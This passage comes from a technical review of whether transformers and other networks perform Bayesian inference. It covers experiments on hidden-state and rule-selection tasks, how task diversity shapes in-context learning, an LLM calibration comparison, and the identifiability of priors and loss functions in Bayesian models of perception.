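The network could not have memorised all of the roughly $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ possible mappings, but it didn't need to consider them all either. Ruling out the outputs already used and giving the rest equal probability produces the exact Bayesian forecast. The set of used outputs is a sufficient statistic for this forecast, just as the counts are for the coin.

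Another task used hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state changes at random and affects what the observer sees. Suppose that someone secretly switches between coin A, which lands heads 80% of the time, and coin B, which does so 20% of the time. They keep the same coin from one toss to the next with probability 0.9, and are equally likely to start with either. If the first toss is heads, the probability that they used coin A is 0.8. The chance of a switch lowers this to $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$ for the next toss, and a second head then raises it to 0.92. In general, the posterior probability $\alpha_t(s)$ of state $s$ after observation $o_t$ is

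$$\alpha_t(s) \propto P(o_t \mid s) \sum_{s'} P(s \mid s')\, \alpha_{t-1}(s')$$

Agarwal and colleagues tested a transformer on sequences with five states and five symbols. Each sequence used new probabilities and began with a header that listed them. On sequences of 20 observations, the length used in training, the transformer's average entropy error was 0.000075 bits and its KL divergence from the Bayesian answer was 0.0001 nats. The entropy error grew to 0.013 bits on sequences of 30 observations and 0.029 bits on sequences of 50.

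The reported measures are not fully consistent. Agarwal and colleagues also give the share of probability that would have to move to turn the network's forecast into the Bayesian one, which is 2.7% for the mappings and 1.8% for the hidden states. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard theorem, the KL divergence must be at least twice the square of this share, which is 0.0015 nats for the mappings and 0.0006 nats for the hidden states. The reported divergences are smaller, so at least one measure for each task must be wrong, but the network's forecasts are close to the Bayesian ones by either measure.

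Longer sequences were a much better test than more sequences of the training length. Agarwal and colleagues trained a variant without attention in its top two layers. At the training length, both networks looked nearly perfect, and the variant's entropy error was only 0.0016 bits. But the variant's error was 0.56 bits at 30 observations and 1.79 bits at 50, on a task where a forecast's entropy can be at most 2.32 bits.

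The network matched the Bayesian forecast less closely in regression, where it had to infer three weights from six noisy examples and forecast a new value. The KL divergence of its forecast from the Bayesian one was 0.034 nats, about 40 times as large as for the mappings.

### Other architectures

Agarwal and colleagues compared the transformer with Mamba, an LSTM and a feedforward network. Mamba and the LSTM are recurrent networks with a fixed-size memory, but in Mamba, the newer design, the current input has more control over how the memory changes. The feedforward network had neither attention nor memory and received the whole sequence as one long list. The researchers added a recall task, in which the network is given 16 pairs of symbols and then has to supply the partner of one of them.

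| Network | Hidden mapping: entropy error (bits) | Hidden states: entropy error (bits) | Recall: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Feedforward | 1.85 | 0.40 | chance |

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that inference consists of separate abilities, and that different architectures have different combinations of them. In their view, inferring the hidden mapping requires accumulating evidence, tracking the hidden states requires updating beliefs about something that changes, and recall requires looking up an item by its content.

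The table is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Its transformer had an error of 0.049 bits on hidden states, but the one described earlier, which was about the same size and tuned for the task, had an error about 650 times smaller. Tuning can therefore change the error by much more than the gap between the transformer and Mamba. The LSTM's failure also doesn't show that gated recurrent networks are unable to follow a changing quantity, since Foucault and Meyniel's networks of 11 units did so almost optimally. However, their coin always changed at the same average rate, which training could build into the weights, whereas the LSTM had to read new rules from the header each time. Agarwal and colleagues limit the LSTM result to their training procedure.

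Agarwal and colleagues use "Bayesian" to mean that the transformer's input-output function matches the posterior predictive. They do not claim that the network has a posterior over its own weights. The errors above establish what this report calls behavioural fit. Agarwal and colleagues also studied the geometry of the network's activations, but that is evidence about the mechanism.

### Choosing between kinds of rule

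In the tasks so far, the network had learned in training which kind of rule would apply. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) made the kind of rule uncertain as well. Suppose a fair coin decides between two kinds of rule for the whole numbers 0 to 15. One kind adds a fixed amount to every number and wraps around after 15, so a shift of 3 sends 14 to 1. There are 16 such shifts, including the shift of zero. The other kind is any one-to-one mapping of these numbers onto themselves, of which there are about $2 \times 10^{13}$.

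The first pair gives no evidence about the kind of rule, because both kinds give every output a probability of 1/16. But if the rule is a shift, the first pair fixes its size, so the second output is certain, while under a random mapping that output has a probability of only 1/15. If the second pair matches the shift, the odds become 15 to 1 in favour of a shift. A third matching pair multiplies them by 14, a fourth by 13, and so on.

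| Pairs that fit a shift | Odds in favour of a shift | Posterior probability of a shift | Forecast for the output a shift predicts next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 0.500 | 0.533 |
| 2 | 15 to 1 | 0.938 | 0.942 |
| 3 | 210 to 1 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| 4 | 2,730 to 1 | 0.9996 | 0.9997 |

The forecast is slightly higher than the posterior probability because a random mapping might also produce the predicted output. After three pairs, the Bayesian forecast has an entropy of 0.056 bits, compared with 3.7 bits for a learner that considers only random mappings. Averaging over each kind of rule favours shifts, just as it favoured the fair coin over one of unknown bias in the third section. A single pair that doesn't fit reduces the probability of a shift to zero.

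Dalal and colleagues worked backwards from the network's forecast to the probability it implicitly gave to a shift. If $q$ is the forecast for the output that a shift predicts and $m$ outputs remain unused, the implied probability is

$$\frac{q - 1/m}{1 - 1/m}$$

For example, a forecast of 0.90 after two pairs implies a probability of 0.89, but the correct value is 0.94. A transformer with 2.8 million weights was off by 0.04 on average. Its entropy error was 0.12 bits, compared with 0.005 bits for a network with 152 million weights. When a pair contradicted the shift, the smaller model's uncertainty jumped in a single step, as it should.

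### Renaming the symbols

The results changed completely when Dalal and colleagues gave the symbols new meanings in every sequence. A header listed the symbols in their new order. If the header began "k, b, m", k stood for 0, b for 1 and m for 2, so a shift of 2 would send k to m.

A Bayesian who can read the header gives the same answers as before. Renaming the symbols turns each possible rule into an equivalent rule under the new names. The renamed rule has the same prior probability as the original and gives the renamed data the same likelihood, so its posterior probability is also the same.

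The transformer's entropy error rose from 0.12 to 1.28 bits. Making the network more than 100 times larger lowered the error only to 1.17 bits, and training a medium-sized network for more than three times as long made no difference.

The network's average error was 1.28 bits with 16 symbols and 2.30 bits with 64. A network that only ruled out used outputs, and gave no weight to a possible shift, would have average errors of about 1.27 and 2.29 bits. The network had apparently learned to predict as a Bayesian who believes that every rule is a random mapping.

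Dalal and colleagues then looked for the cause and found that the difficulty lay in combining decoding with arithmetic. When they gave the symbols arbitrary names but kept them the same in every sequence, the error was only 0.009 bits, so the network didn't need to see actual numbers. A network trained only to decode the header reached 100% accuracy within 1,500 steps. But a network trained to decode a symbol, add a given shift and name the result was right only 18.6% of the time after 150,000 steps, compared with 6.25% for guessing.

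Renaming the symbols did not make the network less accurate on rules that need no arithmetic. Dalal and colleagues tested rules that swap symbols in pairs, so that if k goes to m, then m goes to k. To detect such a rule, the network only has to check whether the current input was an earlier output. Its entropy error was 0.011 bits with numbers and 0.009 bits with symbols that changed meaning in every sequence. When the network also had to distinguish these swaps from rules that move symbols in cycles of three, the error was larger, at about 0.08 bits, with or without renaming.

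Some arithmetic was too difficult for the network even with fixed numbers. It learned to recognise multiplication by a constant, with an error of 0.03 bits, but failed on rules of the form $ax + b$, with an error of 1.11 bits. A network nine times as large did no better. The network might still learn these rules with longer training and a gradual increase in difficulty, which Dalal and colleagues had used for shifts but did not try here. Without that gradual increase, a network learning shifts made no visible progress for 80,000 steps and then suddenly succeeded.

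All these failures happened on the kind of sequence the networks had trained on. The Bayesian forecast has a short formula and would have given the lowest training loss, but gradient descent did not find weights that produced it.

### How many tasks the network has seen

A network can also do better on new tasks because it misses the Bayesian answer for its training tasks. Raventós, Paul and colleagues studied this with regression problems in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023). Each task was a list of eight weights, and the network saw up to 16 noisy examples of a task before each forecast. The researchers trained the network only on a fixed set of tasks drawn from a Gaussian distribution.

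There are two natural priors for such a network. One gives equal probability to the tasks in the training set and none to any other. The other is the Gaussian from which the tasks came. Consider tasks with a single weight $w$ and a noise variance $\sigma^2$ of 0.25, and suppose that the training set contains only $w = 1$ and $w = -1$. After one example with input $x = 1$ and output $y = 0.4$, the two estimates of $w$ are

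$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\, e^{-(y - w_i x)^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_i e^{-(y - w_i x)^2/2\sigma^2}} \approx 0.92, \qquad \frac{xy}{x^2 + \sigma^2} = 0.32$$

The estimate on the left uses the training set as its prior, which makes $w = 1$ almost certain. The other, called ridge regression, uses the Gaussian with a variance of one. The left-hand estimate is better on average for tasks from training, but if the task is new, with a true weight of 0.4, say, no amount of data will bring it to the right answer.

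The Bayesian estimate that uses the training tasks as its prior has the lowest squared error on those tasks, so training should produce it. With up to about 64 training tasks, it did, and the transformers predicted well on those tasks but poorly on new ones. With more tasks, the transformers moved away from this estimate and towards ridge regression. They then did much better on new tasks than this estimate would have, but slightly worse than possible on their training tasks.

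Raventós and colleagues also found a threshold in the number of training tasks, between 16,384 and 32,768. Training on more examples of the same tasks brought the network closer to the estimate based on the training set when the number of tasks was below the threshold, and closer to ridge regression when it was above. Weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, lowered the threshold, and larger networks had a higher one.

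This pattern makes sense if the network has limited room to memorise tasks. A list of 32,768 tasks contains 262,144 numbers, whereas ridge regression needs only the current examples and the noise variance. Whether the network counts as Bayesian depends on the choice of prior. The title describes the result as non-Bayesian, which is right if the prior covers only the training tasks, but the network's forecasts are close to those of a Bayesian with a Gaussian prior.

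### How the two strategies compete during training

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, tried to predict which prior a transformer will appear to use. They call the two candidates the memorising predictor and the generalising predictor. For a network trained only on coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, the memorising predictor puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 0.80 after seven heads in ten tosses. The generalising predictor puts it at 8/12, or about 0.67, if it assumes all biases are equally likely.

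In their model, the network's forecast is a weighted average of the two. The weight on the memorising predictor is its posterior probability, and the log odds in its favour after $N$ steps of training are

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \ln 2\,\left(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorising predictor's average loss on the training tasks is than the generalising predictor's. $K_M$ and $K_G$ measure the complexity of the memorising and generalising predictors, estimated from the compressed size of their code and data. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ come from fitting the model to transformers. If $\eta$ were −0.85, the weight on the memorising predictor would be 0.3, and the forecast in the coin example would be about 0.71.

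Early in training, the complexity term dominates and favours the generalising predictor. The memorising predictor's advantage in loss grows with $N$ and eventually outweighs the complexity term, so a network can generalise well at first and lose the ability later. With more training tasks, the memorising predictor becomes more complex and its advantage in loss shrinks, which delays the switch to memorising. The training time before the switch grows faster than the ratio of the two terms. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, doubling the ratio would quadruple that time.

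This resembles the trade-off in singular learning theory. However, the transformers switched from one solution to the other during training, while gradient descent in the example with two minima stayed where it started.

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the three constants to some combinations of training time and number of tasks, then predicted the transformers' forecasts for other combinations. They did this for regression, a classification task and urns containing different types of balls. The model explained 97% of the variance in the regression forecasts on average, and did similarly well on the other two tasks. Because the model has so few constants, this is much stronger evidence than a good fit from a prior chosen afterwards to match the data.

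The theory's model initially failed in three classification conditions because its complexity estimate did not reflect how easily a transformer memorises a few items. Wurgaft and colleagues corrected for this by hand. Networks trained at a constant learning rate also tended to stop changing before they reached the memorising predictor. A weighted average of two predictors may describe a network's forecasts well, but this does not show that the network contains both predictors and averages them.

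Wurgaft and colleagues disagree with Raventós and colleagues about how networks trained on many tasks eventually behave. In their own regression experiments, these networks moved closer to ridge regression throughout training, as Raventós and colleagues had reported, but they moved towards the memorising predictor even faster. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore expect the networks to end up closer to the memorising predictor, though perhaps only after a very long time. They call this a refutation, but the eventual switch to memorisation is an extrapolation, and the two groups largely agree on how the networks behave in training runs of ordinary length.

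### Large language models

Nobody knows the probabilities underlying the text that language models learn from, so it is hard to say what prior the models should have. Dalal and colleagues nevertheless gave five of them the task with paired swaps. In each prompt, they stated that a function was a one-to-one mapping of the numbers 0 to 15, listed some pairs, and asked for the next output. For example, after listing a pair that sent 3 to 9, they might ask where the function sends 9.

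| Model | Entropy error (bits) | Error in implied probability of a swap rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.07 | 0.42 |
| Small transformer trained on the task | 0.011 | 0.004 |

The language models became more certain as they received more pairs, and their implied probabilities moved in the right direction. But they were far less accurate than the small transformer. Dalal and colleagues put the gap at a factor of 55, based on GPT-4o's entropy error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a slightly lower entropy error, but its implied probabilities were no better than a constant answer of 0.5.

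Dalal and colleagues call the gap directional, meaning that its direction is more trustworthy than its size. The size is less certain partly because they had to estimate the models' probabilities. For the OpenAI models, they could see the probabilities of only the five most probable answers, so they spread the remaining probability evenly over the others. For Claude and Gemini, they drew 20 answers per question and used the frequencies. If a model gave 13 outputs equal probability, this sampling would on average make it look about half a bit more certain than it was. That bias is almost as large as Claude Sonnet 4.5's entropy error, although it is much smaller when one answer dominates.

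The prior is a more serious problem. The small transformer had learned from training that half of all rules were swaps, but the prompt did not mention swaps. Suppose the first three pairs multiply the odds of a swap rule by 17. A learner that started with a probability of 0.5 should now be at 0.94. One that started at 0.01 should be at only 0.15, and would appear badly calibrated even though it had updated correctly. The errors in the table therefore combine mistaken updating with different priors, and separating the two would require an estimate of each model's prior.

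Accuracy also depended on how the model gave its answer. When Dalal and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to reason step by step, it was right 9% of the time, close to the 6.25% expected from guessing. Its reasoning correctly limited the answer to unused numbers but missed the pairing. When they read its probabilities for the next number directly, its top choice was right 21% of the time, and the correct answer had a probability of 98.7% where the evidence for a swap was strong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash also did no better than guessing when they reasoned step by step. Dalal and colleagues used a single prompt template and small samples, and stronger models have since replaced all five, so the poor results may not apply to current systems.

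## Can the prior and the loss be recovered from behaviour?

The language models in the previous section may have updated badly or started from a different prior, and their answers alone are not enough to tell which. Every Bayesian model of behaviour faces this problem, because the modeller has to infer the prior, the likelihood and the loss function from responses.

### The charge of unfalsifiability

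In 2012 the psychologists Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis accused Bayesian modellers of telling "just so" stories. If modellers can choose the prior, the likelihood and the loss function freely, they argued, the models can fit almost any result and cannot be refuted. For example, suppose someone sees seven heads in ten tosses of the coin and puts the chance of another head at only 0.30. A modeller can match this by adding 15 imaginary tails to the uniform prior, which makes the Bayesian forecast 8/27, or about 0.30.

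Griffiths, Chater and colleagues reply in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)* that the charge confuses models with frameworks. An experiment can refute a specific model. For example, the prior with 15 imaginary tails also implies a forecast of 1/17, or about 0.06, before any tosses, so it is wrong for a person who starts at 0.5. A framework is a set of tools for building models, and no single experiment can refute it. Scientists keep a framework if its models make new predictions that succeed, and abandon it if the models need constant patching.

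They also deny that Bayesian models have more freedom than their rivals. Someone who models the mind as a neural network can choose the architecture, the learning rule, the starting weights and the training data. In their view, Bayesian assumptions attract more criticism because modellers have to state them openly. They give the example that people recognise common words faster, roughly in line with the logarithm of a word's frequency. Network modellers build in a logarithm because it fits the data, whereas a Bayesian model can explain the effect by using word frequencies as the prior. They accept that anyone who claims people are optimal needs strong independent constraints on the prior, such as measured frequencies.

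This is a fair defence of individual models, but Bayesian frameworks are still flexible even if other frameworks are equally so. A modeller whose prior fails can always try another, so we need to know how much behaviour the whole collection of priors, likelihoods and loss functions could produce, which is a mathematical question.

### Behaviour that no prior can explain

Part of the answer comes from the complete class theorem, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. A decision rule is *admissible* if no other rule does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. According to the theorem, every admissible rule is Bayes-optimal for some prior when there are finitely many states, observations and responses.

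Suppose coin A lands heads 80% of the time and coin B 20% of the time, and someone has to name the coin after one toss. There are four rules that don't involve chance:

| Rule | Errors if the coin is A | Errors if the coin is B | Prior probability of A that makes the rule optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say A | 0% | 100% | 0.8 or more |
| Say A after heads, B after tails | 20% | 20% | 0.2 to 0.8 |
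| Always say B | 100% | 0% | 0.2 or less |
| Say B after heads, A after tails | 80% | 80% | none |

Plotting each rule as a point whose coordinates are its two error rates shows why the theorem holds. Choosing between rules at random fills in the region between the points. An admissible rule lies on the lower-left edge of this region, where a straight line can touch the region without crossing it, and the slope of that line gives the prior odds. The rule in the bottom row is not on that edge, because the second rule makes fewer errors with either coin.

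So a person who ignores the toss and always says A counts as Bayesian, with a strong prior for A. The theorem also takes the likelihood and the loss function as given. If a modeller can also choose the loss, even the rule in the bottom row is optimal under a loss that is lower for wrong answers than for right ones.

The prior can also be very strange, especially with infinitely many states, where the theorem needs extra conditions. The frequency-reporter from the first section estimates a coin's bias as 1 after a single head. Under squared error, this estimate is optimal if the prior allows only two-headed and two-tailed coins. A sequence with both heads and tails is impossible under that prior, so Bayes' rule gives no posterior and doesn't rule out any estimate. Being Bayes-optimal for some prior is therefore a weak requirement that mostly excludes rules that waste information.

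In *Tests of Bayesian Rationality*, Molavi (2021) asks which changes in belief could convince an economist that people do not follow Bayes' rule. The economist knows the exact beliefs of a very large group of people, who all start from the same prior, before and after they receive some information. These data are unrealistically good, but they don't include the information itself or what people believed about its source.

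Molavi's example has two possible states, which could stand for a drug that works and one that doesn't. Everyone starts with a probability of 0.5 that the drug works. Later, a quarter of the group put it at 0.8, and the rest are certain. Everyone has moved in the same direction, which looks like wishful thinking. Yet each of them could be a perfect Bayesian who began with these beliefs about the news to come:

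| | Encouraging news | Conclusive good news | Bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Drug doesn't work | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.4375 |

After encouraging news, the probability that the drug works is 0.25/0.3125, or 0.8, and after conclusive news it is 1. People expected bad news to come 44% of the time, but it never does. Someone can follow Bayes' rule and still be wrong about the source of their information, as these people were.

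Molavi proves that an economist can explain almost any pattern of beliefs in this way. With finitely many states, the only exception is a person who comes to believe something that their prior ruled out completely. This holds even if the person's prior matches the real frequency of the states, if the economist follows them for longer, or if the economist sees some of their information but cannot rule out that they have private sources. With infinitely many states there is one more restriction. The likelihood of a signal cannot exceed one, so a signal that someone expected with probability $s$ can multiply the probability of any state by at most $1/s$. Molavi (2025), in *Misspecified Bayesianism*, shows that this kind of limit rules out posteriors with heavier tails than the prior, such as a Gaussian posterior that is wider than a Gaussian prior. *Dynamic Choices and Common Learning* (2021)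 shows that, in its model, any beliefs that explain a finite set of choices could have come from Bayesian updating.

Tests become possible when the economist knows more. If people understand how their information arises, their posteriors must average to the prior. In the example, the average is $0.25 \times 0.8 + 0.75 \times 1 = 0.95$ and the prior is 0.5, so the group fails this test. If the economist knows every signal that people could have received, they can check whether the prior lies between the lowest and highest posteriors, as it must. The group fails this test too, because the posteriors are 0.8 and 1, and 0.5 is below both.

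A related test in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) compares how far beliefs move with how much uncertainty they lose. Movement is the squared change in a probability $p$, uncertainty is $p(1-p)$, and for a Bayesian the movement should equal the lost uncertainty on average. Only the people whose beliefs are tested need to know how the signals arise, not the economist running the test. The test can miss violations, because a single update from a prior of exactly one half always passes. The group in the drug example passes for this reason, with both amounts equal to 0.21.

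Molavi's result is therefore most damaging for data from everyday life. In an experiment, the researcher can control what people see and tell them how it is generated. Perception experiments are an intermediate case, since the researcher controls the picture on the screen but not the noisy signal it produces in the brain.

### How a prior can hide a loss function

Hahn, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception*, work out what such experiments can reveal. They consider tasks in which people see a stimulus, such as a tilted bar, and reproduce its value $\theta$, here the angle. The brain receives a noisy internal measurement

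$$m = F(\theta) + \text{noise}$$

where $F$ is the encoding function and the noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$. The observer knows $F$ and $\sigma$ and gives the Bayes-optimal response. This is the kind of correct belief about signals that Molavi's economist could not take for granted. The loss is the size of the error raised to a power $p$, so $p = 2$ is squared error, and larger exponents penalise big errors more heavily.

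How precisely the brain encodes each angle depends on the *Fisher information*:

$$J(\theta) = \frac{F'(\theta)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

Where $F$ is steep, a small change in angle produces a large change in the measurement, so $J$ is high and people can detect small differences. When noise is low, responses have a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{J}$.

$J$ can be recovered from responses whatever the prior and loss are. A larger measurement always leads to a larger response, so the prior and loss cannot change how often the response to one angle exceeds the response to another. Suppose that two bars differ by 1° and the response to the larger angle is higher in 61% of pairs, which is 11 percentage points above chance. Hahn and colleagues' formula gives $\sqrt{J}$ by multiplying this excess per degree by $2\sqrt{\pi}$, about 3.5. So $\sqrt{J}$ is about 0.39 per degree, and the responses have a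 standard deviation of about 2.6°.

The prior has to come from the bias, which is the average response minus the true value. Write the prior as $\pi(\theta)$. For squared error and low noise,

$$\text{bias}(\theta) = \frac{1}{J(\theta)}\,\frac{d\log \pi(\theta)}{d\theta} + \frac{d}{d\theta}\!\left(\frac{1}{J(\theta)}\right)$$

The left-hand term pulls responses towards angles that are more probable under the prior, and pulls harder where encoding is poor. The other term pushes responses away from angles that the brain encodes well. An experimenter who knows $J$ and knows that the loss is squared error can solve this equation for the prior.

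If the loss has a different exponent, the right-hand term gains a factor of $(p+2)/4$. But the derivative of $1/J$ equals $-1/J$ times the derivative of $\log J$, so a suitable change in the prior can cancel the effect. An observer with exponent $p_1$ and prior $\pi_1$ has the same bias as one with exponent $p_2$ and prior

$$\pi_2(\theta) \propto \pi_1(\theta)\, J(\theta)^{(p_2-p_1)/4}$$

Suppose responses have a standard deviation of 2° for vertical bars and 4° for oblique ones, so that $J$ is four times higher at vertical. With a flat prior and squared error, $1/J$ rises from 4 to 16 over 45°, and responses shift away from vertical by 0.27° on average. Raising the loss exponent from 2 to 8 multiplies this shift by 2.5, to 0.67°. A prior that is $4^{6/4} = 8$ times higher at vertical than at oblique angles pulls responses back by 0.40°, returning the average shift to 0.27°. With low noise,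 the two observers therefore respond in the same way, even though one has a flat prior and the other has a prior that favours vertical.

Other loss functions need other priors to match:

| Loss function | Prior at vertical divided by prior at oblique |
|---|---|
| Peak of the posterior | 0.35 |
| Absolute error ($p = 1$) | 0.71 |
| Squared error ($p = 2$) | 1 |
| $p = 4$ | 2 |
| $p = 8$ | 8 |

For the posterior's peak, the exponent in the formula is −1. Hahn and colleagues checked the prediction on 10,000 simulated responses from an observer with a flat prior. They recovered the encoding correctly under every loss function they tried, but they recovered the prior correctly only when they assumed the correct loss. They could not tell from the quality of the fit which loss was correct. If $J$ is the same everywhere, this particular problem does not arise, because the recovered prior is the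 same under every loss in this family.

The loss people minimise may also differ from the one an experiment sets. Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors*, note that movements take effort, so someone whose throws fall short may expect nearby targets or may be saving energy. They train a neural network to approximate the best action for many combinations of prior, noise and loss, then use it to infer a probability distribution over those combinations from a person's responses. A modeller can then see when a change in the prior could compensate for a change in the loss.

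### Why several noise levels help

Showing each stimulus for less time, or at lower contrast, increases the noise in the brain's measurements. Hahn and colleagues prove that, in most cases, enough trials at two low levels of noise determine the encoding, the prior and the loss exponent. The experimenter doesn't need to know how noisy each condition is, only that the noise differs.

The formula for swapping priors is the same at every noise level, because more noise divides $J$ by the same factor everywhere and so leaves the shape of $\pi_2$ unchanged. But the formula describes only the largest part of the bias, which is proportional to $\sigma^2$. Smaller parts, starting with one proportional to $\sigma^4$, can differ between the two observers.

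Suppose this difference is 0.16° in the noisier condition. A modeller with the wrong loss function can remove it by adjusting the prior a little more. If the noise falls by half, the difference shrinks to a sixteenth, or 0.01°, but the effect of the adjustment shrinks only to a quarter, or 0.04°. The model is then wrong by 0.03° in the opposite direction. Because an observer has only one prior, the modeller must use the same adjustment at both noise levels, and no single adjustment removes the difference at both.

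Because such differences are small, detecting them takes many trials. In simulations with one noise level, even 40,000 trials were sometimes too few to identify the loss function. Going from one noise level to four could help more than doubling the number of trials.

There are exceptions, and one is common in psychology. For quantities such as duration, the smallest difference that people can detect often grows in proportion to the quantity, a pattern called Weber's law. An encoding function with this property is $F(\theta) = \log\theta$. Modellers often combine it with a lognormal prior, which is Gaussian on the logarithmic scale, with some mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$. The posterior is then Gaussian on the same scale, and the best response $\hat\theta$ satisfies

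$$\log\hat\theta = w\,m + (1-w)\left(\mu + \frac{(p-1)\,\tau^2}{2}\right), \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

Changing the noise changes only $w$. The centre of the prior and the loss exponent appear only inside the bracket, where a change in one can always offset a change in the other. With $\tau = 0.2$, for example, a prior centred on 800 milliseconds with squared error gives exactly the same responses as one centred on 710 milliseconds with an exponent of 8, at every noise level.

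Hahn and colleagues prove that exceptions like this have zero volume in the space of possible models, so a model drawn at random would almost never be one. But they draw the prior and the encoding independently in their proof, which may not be realistic for brains. According to the efficient coding hypothesis, brains encode the stimuli they meet most often with the most precision, which would link the encoding to the prior.

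### Angles and time intervals

Hahn and colleagues then reanalysed an experiment by de Gardelle and colleagues, in which people reproduced the orientation of striped patches that appeared for 20, 40, 80, 160 or 1,000 milliseconds. At every duration, the recovered Fisher information was highest for vertical and horizontal patterns. Once adjusted for overall noise, the Fisher information curves had nearly the same shape across durations. They also agreed with separate measurements of the smallest differences that people can detect, and with how often each orientation occurs in photographs. These independent checks make the recovery of the encoding the most convincing part of the analysis.

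The loss function was harder to find. With 2,000 trials at a single duration, the log likelihoods of the best and worst exponents generally differed by less than 5. When the same number of trials was spread over two durations with very different noise, the difference could exceed 20. All 9,936 trials together favoured a high exponent, such as 8, and an almost flat prior, which matched the distribution of orientations shown in the experiment.

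By the formula for swapping priors, a modeller who assumed squared error, as many do, would instead have concluded from the same responses at one low noise level that people expect vertical and horizontal patterns to be rare. The estimated exponent also depends on the assumption that the loss is a power of the error. The theory does not cover asymmetric losses, such as one for which overestimates are worse than underestimates.

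The second dataset came from Remington and colleagues, who asked people to reproduce time intervals. Responses were biased towards the middle of the range, and a Weber's-law encoding with a roughly lognormal prior described them well, but every loss function fitted equally well. The experiment had only one noise level, so Hahn and colleagues simulated a version with four. They still could not identify the loss function, as the theory predicts.

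They suggest changing the prior instead. If people first got used to intervals that were mostly short or long, with few in between, their prior might develop two peaks and no longer be lognormal. In simulations with several noise levels, such a prior was enough to identify the loss function. Nobody has yet tried this with people.

All these results assume that the observer is Bayesian. They show how to find its prior and loss, but fitting the same model to a non-Bayesian system would also produce a best-fitting prior and loss. Some non-Bayesian systems can be detected because the fitted model fails to reproduce the biases and variability in their data. The next section describes a stricter check, the transfer test. The theory also covers only quantities that vary along one dimension, so it does not apply to many Bayesian models of language or reasoning.

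### Reading a prior from a network's own predictions

Researchers usually compare a transformer's forecasts with those from a few candidate priors. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, show how such comparisons can fail. For example, a regression task might have two weights and a single observation that their sum is about 1. Under a Gaussian prior, the posterior has one peak, at 0.5 for each weight. Under a prior that favours one of the weights being zero, the posterior has two peaks, near (1, 0) and (0, 1), but its mean is also 0.5 for each weight. If a new input's output is the difference between the weights, the average forecast is 0 in both cases, although under the two-peak posterior the true answer is probably near 1 or −1. Comparing the average forecasts by squared error would therefore not distinguish the two priors.

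A single coin forecast is similarly limited because, as the first section showed, a broad posterior and a narrow one can give the same forecast. The forecasts after further tosses distinguish the two posteriors.

*Predictive Monte Carlo* extracts this information by letting the network continue its own sequence. For a network trained on coin tosses, it works as follows:

1. Start with no tosses and ask the network for the probability of heads.
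2. Draw a toss with that probability, add it to the sequence, and ask again. Continue for several hundred tosses.
3. Record the fraction of heads, which estimates the bias of the coin that the network has in effect invented.
4. Repeat from the beginning many times. The recorded fractions are approximate samples from the network's implicit prior.

Starting from real tosses instead of an empty sequence gives samples from the implicit posterior.

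The result is easy to verify for a network that makes exact forecasts under the uniform prior. The chance of two heads in the first two tosses is $1/2 \times 2/3 = 1/3$. Two tails also have a chance of 1/3, and so does one of each. After $N$ tosses, every number of heads from 0 to $N$ is equally likely, so the fractions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as a uniform prior requires. A device that always forecasts 0.5 would produce fractions close to 0.5, which corresponds to a prior that all coins are fair. With 100 tosses per run, however, these fractions would have a standard deviation of 0.05 by chance alone, so short runs make a prior look wider than it is.

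Aswadi and colleagues tried this on a transformer trained with uniformly distributed biases. The samples closely followed the uniform prior, and after a prompt with 5 ones and 27 zeros they followed the correct posterior, which has a mean of 0.18. For regression, the researchers supplied random inputs, let the network generate the outputs, and fitted regression weights to these pairs by least squares. A network trained on only eight regression tasks had an implicit prior concentrated on those eight, rather than one matching the Gaussian distribution they came from. The task-diversity threshold from the previous section also appeared in the recovered posteriors. For networks trained on urns of coloured balls, it appeared there even though it was not visible in the forecasts after prompts of the same length.

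Molavi's result does not rule out this method, because researchers can observe the network's beliefs about its future data. They can read the probability it gives to every possible next symbol and restart it thousands of times from the same point, neither of which is possible with a person.

The method's most important assumption about the network is *exchangeability*, which means that the network gives a sequence the same probability whatever order its symbols are in. Bruno de Finetti proved that if forecasts have this property for sequences of any length, they are always those of a Bayesian with some prior over the biases. A similar theorem, based on counts of transitions, covers tasks in which each symbol depends on the one before.

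Weaker conditions are enough to make the fraction of heads converge in each run. One is the *martingale property*, which requires the forecast to stay the same on average if the next toss follows the network's own probabilities. For example, after seven heads in ten tosses, the coin model gives heads a probability of 2/3. Its forecast then rises to 9/13 if the next toss is heads (probability 2/3) or falls to 8/13 if it is tails (probability 1/3), for an average of 2/3.

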